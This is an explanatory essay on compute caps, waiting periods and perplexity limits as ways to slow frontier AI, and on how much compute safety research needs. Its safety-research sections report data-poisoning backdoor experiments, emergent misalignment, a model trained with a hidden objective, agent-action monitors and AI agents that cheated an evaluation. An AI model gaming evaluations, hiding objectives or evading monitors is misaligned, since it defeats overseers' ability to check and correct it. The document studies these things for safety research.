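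## How much a cap would slow AI

With less compute, developers train smaller models and test fewer ideas, and both should slow progress. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that spending on compute has reliably produced more capable models. The size of the effect is harder to establish, because better methods can partly make up for the lost compute.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models research with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

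pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Suppose the company in Dean and Larsen's example, which used 64 percent of its compute for capabilities R&D, is capped at 15 percent. Its researchers keep 0.15 ÷ 0.64, or 23 percent, of their compute. If labour (the research work that people and AI agents do) stays the same, the pace of research falls to 0.23^0.45, or about 52 percent of what it would have been. But the company's coding agents also run on the capped compute. If agents did all the research and their numbers fell in proportion to the compute, the pace would fall to 23 percent.

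The exponents are assumptions. With labour unchanged, AI progress would run at 65 percent of its uncapped pace if the exponent on compute were 0.3, and at 42 percent if it were 0.6.

Recent experience at Anthropic suggests that researchers run short of compute. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that staff informally claimed AI tools had made researchers twelve times as productive. O'Shei argues that faster coding only increases the demand for chips, since testing an idea still takes time on a cluster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's pace of progress doubled between October 2025 and October 2026, and attributed 80 percent of the speed-up to AI itself. Tadepalli puts that share below half after allowing for growth in R&D compute, and concludes that regulators should favour limits on such compute. Outsiders can't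 check much of this, because METR's public report leaves out most of the evidence it found most informative.

### Faster algorithmic progress

A cap on the size of training runs becomes less effective as methods improve. The common estimate, from 2024, is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, but progress may have sped up since. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Larger training runs may explain part of the improvement, and so may training on more code, since the test text came from OpenAI's own code.

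A disclosure from Anthropic is more direct evidence of better methods. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Grok 4 had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. A ban on runs above 10^26 FLOP would therefore have left most of Anthropic's 2026 models legal, and Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP is more than ten times what any of those models used.

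### The compute behind 36 past discoveries

A cap could still slow algorithmic progress if new methods take a lot of compute to discover. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this on past discoveries. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 methods behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All of them concern pretraining, the first and usually largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For each method, Barnett went back to the original paper, added up the operations in its experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware, wherever the paper gave enough detail. The totals varied enormously:

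| Method | Year | Operations in the original experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the design behind most language models | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the transformer's main calculations | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, a guide to balancing model size and data | 2022 | 1 × 10^23 |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 4 × 10^23 |

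Nine of the 36 methods took hardly any operations. Most of these rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. But some needed many chips at once. PTD-P, which spreads training across a large cluster, used hardware equal to about 480 H100s.

Barnett also found that about half of the 36 methods would still have been possible even if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2. The same was true of a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

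The caps in actual proposals are looser than the ones Barnett tested. By Barnett's figures, all 36 projects used less than 10^24 FLOP, the level at which both the Miotti–Wasil treaty and the MIRI agreement ban a training run. Two-thirds used less than 10^22, below which MIRI would let anyone train without permission. These totals cover all the experiments in a paper, so individual runs were even smaller. The limits on run size would have banned none of these discoveries, which helps explain why MIRI also wants to restrict research on methods.

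The study is weaker evidence about an R&D share cap. Barnett counted only published experiments on methods that worked. If a company tests twenty ideas for each one it keeps, the nineteen failures also use compute, and a share cap would force it to test fewer ideas. The figures also leave out many later tests at full scale and everything after pretraining. But researchers short of compute would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner, so a cap might rule out fewer discoveries than Barnett's count suggests.

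Discoveries also require more and more compute. Excluding the nine methods that used the least, the number of operations used to develop a new method grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware about doubled each year. If both trends continue, the median project in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps near those levels might then slow progress.

### Overhang

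The time a cap gains depends on when it applies and how much overhang it leaves. Calero explains this with a "critical window", a stretch of progress shortly before AI becomes dangerous. Preparation is most useful then, because models are similar to the dangerous ones and can help with safety research.

Suppose that the window opens 12 months from now and that AI would take 12 months to pass through it at its normal pace. Different limits would change the timeline as follows:

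| Limit | Window opens | Window closes | Time inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| Pause from month 6 to month 12, then normal pace | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 months |
| Same pause, then progress 20 percent faster | Month 17 | Month 27 | 10 months |
| Half speed from month 6 until the window closes | Month 18 | Month 42 | 24 months |

A short pause before the critical window delays the window without lengthening it. It can even shorten the window, because chips get cheaper and methods improve during the pause, and developers then use all the improvements at once. Calero raises this objection to the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for after GPT-4's release. A limit that stays in force throughout the window lengthens it. Since nobody knows when the window will open, Calero prefers limits that regulators can tighten or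 relax, such as a run cap that rises slowly.

An early pause can still be worthwhile. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier. In the third row, researchers lose two months inside the window, but AI leaves the window three months later than it would have without the pause. If regulators never lift a limit, or lift it gradually, there may be no sudden jump.

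Larsen and colleagues add that almost every way of slowing AI builds up an overhang. Under an R&D share cap, a company could switch the many chips that serve its customers back to research. Under a waiting period, it has finished models that it isn't yet allowed to use. As an overhang grows, the limit becomes harder to enforce. Calero points out that the forbidden level of ability becomes cheaper to reach, so more companies and countries can reach it, and anyone who breaks the limit makes a bigger jump.

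### Foreign competitors

Many people object that if American companies slow down, China will overtake them. Amodei wants AI companies to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The objection has some force against a cap that binds only American companies. If Chinese developers kept their pace, the cap could delay the first AI with any given ability by at most the American lead, which averaged seven months up to the end of 2025. American developers progressing at half speed would lose a seven-month lead in 14 months.

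If a cap slowed American developers, Chinese developers might slow down too. The AI Futures Project argues that they would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Under export controls, Chinese developers stayed a few months behind the American leaders, which is consistent with this argument. But they could still make their own discoveries, and Barnett thinks rival states probably already have enough hardware to do so.

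*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the US could slow down and then speed up again if it had to, because by its estimate the US has about nine times as much compute as China. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. If developers in both countries had been using 64 percent of their compute for capabilities R&D and only the Americans cut their share to 15 percent, the Americans would still have about twice as much R&D compute as the Chinese. They would lose the advantage if the cap fell below about 7 percent.

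That calculation treats each country's chips as a single pool, but Parrack considers the possibility that China could pool its compute while the United States could not. The export controls might also fail, or the United States might slow down too much and lose its lead.

Calero gives two more reasons to plan for a slowdown even if China won't join one today. Governments may later become willing to sign an agreement, or the American lead may grow. Lifland (2026) thinks in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that an agreement is probably necessary, because making superintelligence safe would take many more years than the American lead allows. The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI R&D as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume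 development as slowly as it could without losing.

### The AI Futures Project's modelled delays

The AI Futures Project has a computer model of how AI might speed up its own development. The group has used it to estimate how long several measures would delay important milestones:

| Measure | Assumptions | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent R&D share cap | Starts in January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |
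| Waiting period of 60–90 days | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | Same | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | In force throughout the period of rapid progress | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Same | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
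| Six-week delay to a pretraining run | Other R&D continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |

An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better successors. Dean and Larsen call the figure for the share cap a rough estimate. The other figures come from Lifland and are the middle values of wide ranges.

The six-week delay has so little effect because research continues in the meantime, so when the run starts, it can use six more weeks of improvements in method. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. A share cap is much more effective because it slows the research that produces those improvements.

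All of these figures come from a model built by advocates of a slowdown, and they depend on the group's view that AI will soon automate AI research. If that takes much longer than the group expects, the delays could be very different. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay a later milestone, superintelligence, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. But they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results don't provide independent support.

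Greenblatt's formula allows a rough check on the share cap's effect. At 52 percent of the normal pace, research that would have taken 13 months takes 25. A one-year delay is therefore plausible if an intelligence explosion would otherwise have come about 13 months after the cap began. The delay could be longer if the cap also reduced the work that AI agents do. The formula can't predict whether or when an intelligence explosion would come.

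An independent economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a company that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking extra compute for safety research from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but taking it from capabilities research delays them. A safety compute minimum would therefore slow AI only if it left less compute for capabilities research.

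Under the cap that Dean and Larsen propose, safety researchers could use as much compute as their company gave them, as long as their work didn't also make models more capable.

### Waiting periods

Amodei's main proposal for slowing AI is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models. A government agency could make it much longer. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. Amodei compares the idea to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

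Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is modest because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Each wait therefore delays progress by much less than 60 days, although the delays add up over successive models. The wait would slow progress more if each new model were far better than the last. Lifland supports the proposal but wants a longer wait.

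In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Romeo Dean, writing as elifland and romeo, rate share caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally use both, but would accept whichever is politically easier. They also discuss a freeze, which would bar companies from doing AI research with any model above a chosen level of ability. The permitted models would stay at that level until regulators raised it, whereas under a waiting period they would keep improving after a delay.

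Because the wait applies to work on future capabilities, safety researchers could test a new model and use it in their own research as soon as it was ready. California's SB 27 explicitly allows this.

### Limits on perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing limits on how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's abilities come from this one skill. The usual measure is perplexity, or its logarithm, which researchers also call loss. For a text of *N* tokens,

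log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ *N*) × the sum of ln(*p*) over all the tokens,

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50 percent chance would score 0.69, and lower scores are better.

In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects models to gain "further transformative capabilities" as they reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. A developer would cross that range in about seven weeks at the pace Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, compared with 11 months at the earlier pace. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for the monitors that read a model's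 written reasoning, which Pachocki expects to become less reliable.

The main advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute cap is that better methods don't loosen it, because pretraining stops at the same level however little compute it takes to get there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason.

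Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the proposal but listed three drawbacks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it is the weaker model.

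Kaplan's second criticism is that companies could manipulate the measure at almost no cost, by changing training to worsen a model's loss without reducing its abilities. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one.

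The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce badly aligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions Anthropic's further concern that companies could use the time under the limit to find better training methods, which would create an overhang.

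Some compute thresholds share the first of these weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, but developers now rely much more on other methods, such as generating training data and teaching models to reason. A cap could cover these methods if it counted all the compute they use, as Aguirre's does.

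Companies would also have to measure perplexity the same way. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than they are. Measuring the error per character would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily create a shared test.

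They are more worried that reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They still support the proposal as a first standard that others could build on, and would add limits on research into better pretraining. Alongside perplexity, Kaplan would track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

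Under a perplexity limit, safety researchers could run, inspect and retrain any existing model, but they couldn't pretrain one that went beyond the limit, even to study its dangers.

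## What safety research uses compute for

Safety researchers need chips for their experiments and access to models worth studying, and a project may have enough of one but not the other. Training dozens of small models to test a theory about training data takes many chips but doesn't require a state-of-the-art model. To check whether the newest Claude deceives its users, a team needs access to that model but not much hardware. Outsiders can usually query a commercial model through a paid interface, and can sometimes fine-tune it the same way. The company's staff can also examine the model's parameters, internal calculations and training data.

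backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure of under 10^26 FLOP for most of Anthropic's 2026 models includes reinforcement learning. Nearly every safety project whose compute use is known or can be calculated has used far less than 10^26 FLOP. The times below are again based on each chip delivering 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to understand how a model works. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to break down the model's internal calculations into "features". A feature is a pattern that often matches a recognisable idea, such as a famous person or a bug in a program.

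In 2024 Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers thought they were probably still orders of magnitude short of the full number of features. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than it took to train the model. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, interpretability alone would then take more than 10^26 FLOP.

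Actual projects have cost much less, because nobody running them tried to find everything. The same year, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 autoencoders for its small open Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind (2024) put the cost at about 15 percent of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the larger model that helped to teach it. Gemma 2 9B has about 9 billion parameters and learned from 8 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly

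6 × (9 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^12) ≈ 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Fifteen percent of that is 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or about two days of computing on 1,000 chips. The team also had to store about 20 pebibytes of internal calculations on disk, as much data as a million copies of English Wikipedia.

Since then, covering every layer has become practical for larger models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, which covers all Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. It adds tools for following a calculation through the model, so researchers can look for differences between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state. Each extra layer needs more compute and memory, but InfoQ (2026) reports that Google wrote specialised code to keep this increase proportional to the number of layers.

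Finding every feature still takes a lot of compute. An autoencoder can find only as many features as its designers leave room for, and making it bigger brings diminishing returns. OpenAI found in 2024 that ten times as much compute removed only about 18 percent of the error that more compute could remove. Anthropic's remark therefore still holds for a complete catalogue of features, but it is a poor guide to how much compute useful interpretability research needs. Researchers have used the first Gemma Scope to study hallucinations and to identify secret information stored in a model, without having a nearly complete catalogue.

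Google also published both sets of tools, so a university group studying Gemma can download them and skip the compute-intensive step. Building similar tools for a leading commercial model requires the model's parameters, which its developer rarely shares.

### Flawed models and training data

To study a flaw such as deception, researchers often train a model to have it. This can take very little compute. In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. The finding, known as emergent misalignment, prompted a lot of further research.

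The team fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service, so it needed no chips of its own for that model. It also repeated the experiment on an open model with 32 billion parameters. If each example contained 500 tokens, one pass through the data would take 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^6), or about 6 × 10^17 FLOP. A single chip could do that in 24 minutes, though real fine-tuning is less efficient. Other researchers later produced the same effect in a model with only half a billion parameters.

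Researchers also use deliberately flawed models to test their detection methods. In March 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams could examine the model's parameters and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. Four teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the kind of access researchers have can matter more than their number of chips.

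Experiments on training data are the clearest case of research that needs chips. Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many malicious documents an attacker must add to the training data to plant a hidden trigger in a model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and reported in October 2025 that about 250 documents were enough at every size. Training each of the largest models on 260 billion tokens took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The whole set probably took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or a week on 1,000 chips.

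The teams trained their own models, so they didn't need access to a frontier model. But they couldn't tell whether 250 documents would also be enough for a model a hundred times larger. Testing that directly would take a commercial-scale training run, and perhaps several, because the result of a single run can be misleading.

### Audits, evaluations and monitoring

An evaluation mostly consists of running a finished model and checking what it does. Suppose that an auditor holds 1,000 conversations of 20,000 tokens each with a model that uses 200 billion parameters for every token. At two operations per parameter, the model's side of the test takes

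1,000 × 20,000 × 2 × (2 × 10^11) = 8 × 10^18 FLOP,

or less than six hours on one chip at full training efficiency. Inference is usually less efficient than training, and the model needs several chips just to hold its parameters, but the total is still tiny. Tests in which an agent works on a task for days cost far more, as do tests that look for very rare behaviour. An auditor who wants to see a failure that happens once in a million conversations would need about three million conversations to have a 95 percent chance of catching it.

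Access to the model is harder for outside auditors to get than compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything available to the public. Outsiders cannot audit these systems unless the companies share them, however much compute the outsiders have.

Monitoring a model in use takes more compute than testing it, because the amount grows with traffic. If a monitor has a tenth as many parameters as the model it watches and reads every token once, it adds roughly a tenth to the compute used for inference. Anthropic's first published classifiers for blocking dangerous requests added 23.7 percent in early 2025. A year later the company had reduced this to about 1 percent, partly by checking the model's internal calculations first and sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier.

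The number of actions to watch has also grown quickly. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August 2026. A monitor that checks actions before they happen had blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which some 50 go to human reviewers. Running a monitor on all the agents' work takes many chips, even if developing a better one takes few.

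### AI agents as safety researchers

Agents that do safety research need a capable model to run on, but their experiments can be small. Anthropic tested this on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap that the training recovers:

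(trained student − weak teacher) ÷ (best possible student − weak teacher)

Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. Anthropic kept the cost of training and running the agents to about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, by using open models with 4 billion parameters for the student and half a billion for the teacher. The agents also found ways to cheat that the researchers had not foreseen. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in such research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations, which more chips don't directly provide.

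The Decoder reports that the method that scored 0.97 gave no improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Experiments on small models take little compute, but their results may not hold for the models people care about, and only someone with access to a production model can find out.

In a later, more successful experiment, Anthropic had agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and violations of privacy. For each one, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between a small model's score and a perfect score, and their methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic then gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 to work on, before that model had received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best used only about 2,000 training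 examples and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

The tests can't show whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning, and the benchmarks cover fewer kinds of failure than occur in real use. The fine-tuning dataset was so small that an outside group could have afforded to prepare it, but only Anthropic had the unfinished model.

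Automation could greatly increase the amount of compute that safety research needs. At $22 an hour each, a thousand agents working round the clock for a year would cost about $190 million. Whether that is worth paying depends on whether people can check the agents' results.

| Kind of research | Example | Approximate cost | Model it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Gemma Scope | 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP | One whose parameters the researchers have |
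| Deliberately flawed models | Fine-tuning on insecure code | 6 × 10^17 FLOP for the open model | A finished model that they can fine-tune |
| Training data | 72 models with poisoned data | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP | None, since the teams train their own |
| Audits | 1,000 long conversations | 8 × 10^18 FLOP | The model under test |
| Monitoring | Anthropic's classifiers | 1 to 24 percent extra inference | The model in use |
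| Automated research | Nine Claude agents for five days | $18,000 | One able to do research |

### What companies give to safety

Anthropic is unusual in having published an estimate of how much compute it uses for safety research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that from 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work took about 6 percent of the company's R&D compute and R&D done by AI agents took about 12 percent.

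The 6 percent figure is rough. Gan notes that it is based on best-effort labels for a single week, and that Anthropic otherwise plans its compute as one pool without tracking each workload. According to IT之家, Anthropic warns that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure the company's total effort on safety.

Even a small share of Anthropic's compute is a lot of chips. Gan cites an estimate that about 60 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025 went to R&D. Applied to the chips it had at the end of that year, 6 percent of the R&D share comes to

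1,200,000 × 0.60 × 0.06 ≈ 43,000 H100-equivalents.

The true number in July was probably higher, since Anthropic had been adding chips. At the speed assumed here, 43,000 chips could repeat all of Gemma Scope's training in about an hour.

Few people share these chips. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that everyone working on AI safety at the leading companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. If 400 people divided Anthropic's safety compute equally, each would have more than 100 chips. But a few large projects probably use most of it, and researchers with smaller projects may still have to wait for chips.

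It is unclear how much faster safety research would go with more compute. In his economic model, Gan assumes that half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from work such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the compute devoted to safety. On those assumptions, doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth. The assumptions may be wrong, and they average over very different kinds of work, from experiments on training data that may be impossible without more chips to audits that may gain nothing from them.

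### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the compute "we've secured to date" (quoted in Laptop Mag, *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan*, 2024).

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that its compute had never come close to 20 percent. The New Yorker later reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

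The pledge was also vague. One of Fortune's sources, whom Quartz quotes, said OpenAI never settled whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. And because the pledge covered compute secured by July 2023, it would have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's total even if OpenAI had kept it. A fifth of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2023, about 20,000 H100-equivalents, would have been only 1.2 percent of what it had two years later. If "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, the pledge covered more compute.

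Researchers on OpenAI's Superalignment team had access to one of the best models in the world. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens of text, which nobody outside the company could have done at the time. But they complained that they had too few chips. Most academics lack both chips and access to such models.

### Universities, nonprofits and governments

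A typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time in 2024, according to a survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. If all four were H100s, which is generous, the experiments above would take very different lengths of time:

| Experiment | Time on four H100s |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an open model on insecure code | 6 minutes |
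| One 13-billion-parameter model with poisoned data | 5 months |
| All of Gemma Scope | 15 months |
| All 72 poisoned models | 5 years |

Four chips are enough for much of the research on flawed models and small-scale training, but for very little pretraining. They are also too few to run the largest open models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so a researcher needs at least 13 H100s to run it. Publishing a model's parameters therefore doesn't give everyone equal access to it. Renting chips would solve this for a short project, but *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) calls cloud computing prohibitively expensive for much academic work, partly because the price includes the security and reliability that businesses need.

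The compute gap between universities and companies looks smaller in published research. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found that papers using more compute got more citations, but found no strong link between compute and whether the researchers worked in academia or industry. That may be because companies don't publish their most expensive work, and because academics without enough chips choose other questions. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that such groups can still study small models and efficient methods but may be unable to test what companies claim about frontier systems.

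Some organisations lend chips to safety researchers. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, opened a cluster of 256 A100s to them in 2023, with a combined peak speed of about 80 H100s. Governments run much larger machines, such as Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025 as part of the country's AI Research Resource and has 5,448 chips of about the H100's speed. Its capacity is roughly an eighth of that estimated for Anthropic's safety research, and it also serves fields such as medicine and climate science. The whole machine could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in five days and a run of 10^26 FLOP in 17 months.

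Public machines don't automatically help the researchers who have least. In the United States, the top tier of research universities supplied about 71 percent of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and took about three-quarters of the computing time, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*

Public bodies can also provide access to models. When Britain was planning its AI Research Resource in 2023, *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, by Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, recommended that the resource offer researchers paid-for use of frontier models as well as chips. The paper argued that access to the leading models may be a more direct way to let academics scrutinise them than a supercomputer. The US National Science Foundation and Department of Energy have since started partnerships that let scientists use commercial models through their grants.

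Government institutes depend even more on access, since much of their work is testing other people's models. The British and American institutes could assess Kimi K3's hacking skills without training anything. But they and nonprofit evaluators such as METR need the developer's cooperation to study a model whose parameters are secret. Through a paid interface they can run many tests of behaviour, but they would have had the same kind of access as the fourth team in Anthropic's experiment. That team could question the model but never found its hidden objective.

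## The argument that caps hold back safety researchers

Safety researchers use the same chips and study the same models as everyone else in AI, so a limit on AI development might set them back too. The argument has three premises:

1. Important safety research needs many chips or very capable models.
2. A cap takes these away from safety researchers as well.
3. The time that a cap gains does not make up for the loss.

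If all three are true, researchers will know less about controlling dangerous AI when it arrives than they would have without a cap.

An early and influential version of this argument is Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Belrose, an interpretability researcher, was responding to calls for a pause on models stronger than GPT-4. She argued that engineers seldom get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they build it, watch it fail and correct it. A pause would break this feedback loop by restricting researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well.

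Belrose also pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had nothing resembling a general-purpose AI to experiment on. They wrote theory, debated philosophy online and ran a few toy experiments. MIRI led much of the theoretical work and has since said that the work failed. Belrose expected a pause to cause another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

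By 2026, people much more worried about AI than Belrose were making parts of the same argument. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, wants cautious companies to wait until the last moment to slow down, so they can do alignment research with the most advanced AI. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, notes that a company that drops out of the race can spend more on safety but falls behind the frontier. Amodei says researchers could have learned little from the models of 2023. None of the three opposes every slowdown. Alexander would prefer a global pause lasting decades if governments could agree on one, and Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants the world to build the means to slow down.

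MIRI rejects the argument's conclusion because it thinks stronger models are too dangerous to build, even for study. The AI Futures Project also rejects it, because it thinks a well-designed cap would give safety researchers more chips than they have now.

### Keeping up with the newest models

Most safety experiments whose compute use is known could run on a thousand chips in a week or two, so only certain projects need more. Researchers' need for capable models is a stronger argument against caps, because a method that makes one model safe may fail on the next, and nobody can be sure without trying it.

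Suppose a safety method has a 25 percent chance of failing with each new generation of models. The chance that it still works after three generations is 0.75^3, or 42 percent, and after five it is 24 percent. Researchers who could only use old models wouldn't know which methods still worked. In Anthropic's experiments with AI agents, for example, some of the agents' methods carried over to larger models and one did not.

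The same arithmetic also supports slowing down. If each new generation of models has a one-in-four chance of defeating a safety method, developers take a risk whenever they release models faster than researchers can test them. Under a halt, no newer models would appear, and researchers would have time to catch up with the latest one.

Belrose answers that a halt will end some day. Developers would then need methods that work on stronger models nobody has studied, and those models could arrive in a sudden jump because chips had improved in the meantime. She would rather see models improve in small steps, so that developers can use well-tested AI from one generation to help align the next. This is a good objection to a freeze, but it is much weaker against a cap that lets models keep improving slowly, because that would preserve the small steps and leave more time between them.

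Belrose's critics also dispute how much researchers have learned from the feedback loop she describes. Her main example of progress is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training strengthens the kind they prefer. The method turned language models that were hard to control into helpful assistants. In the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, one commenter argued that it may only teach a model to play a nicer character, without changing the goals it would pursue if it became powerful. The commenter added that the failure of MIRI's approach doesn't show that newer approaches will succeed, since all of them could fail.

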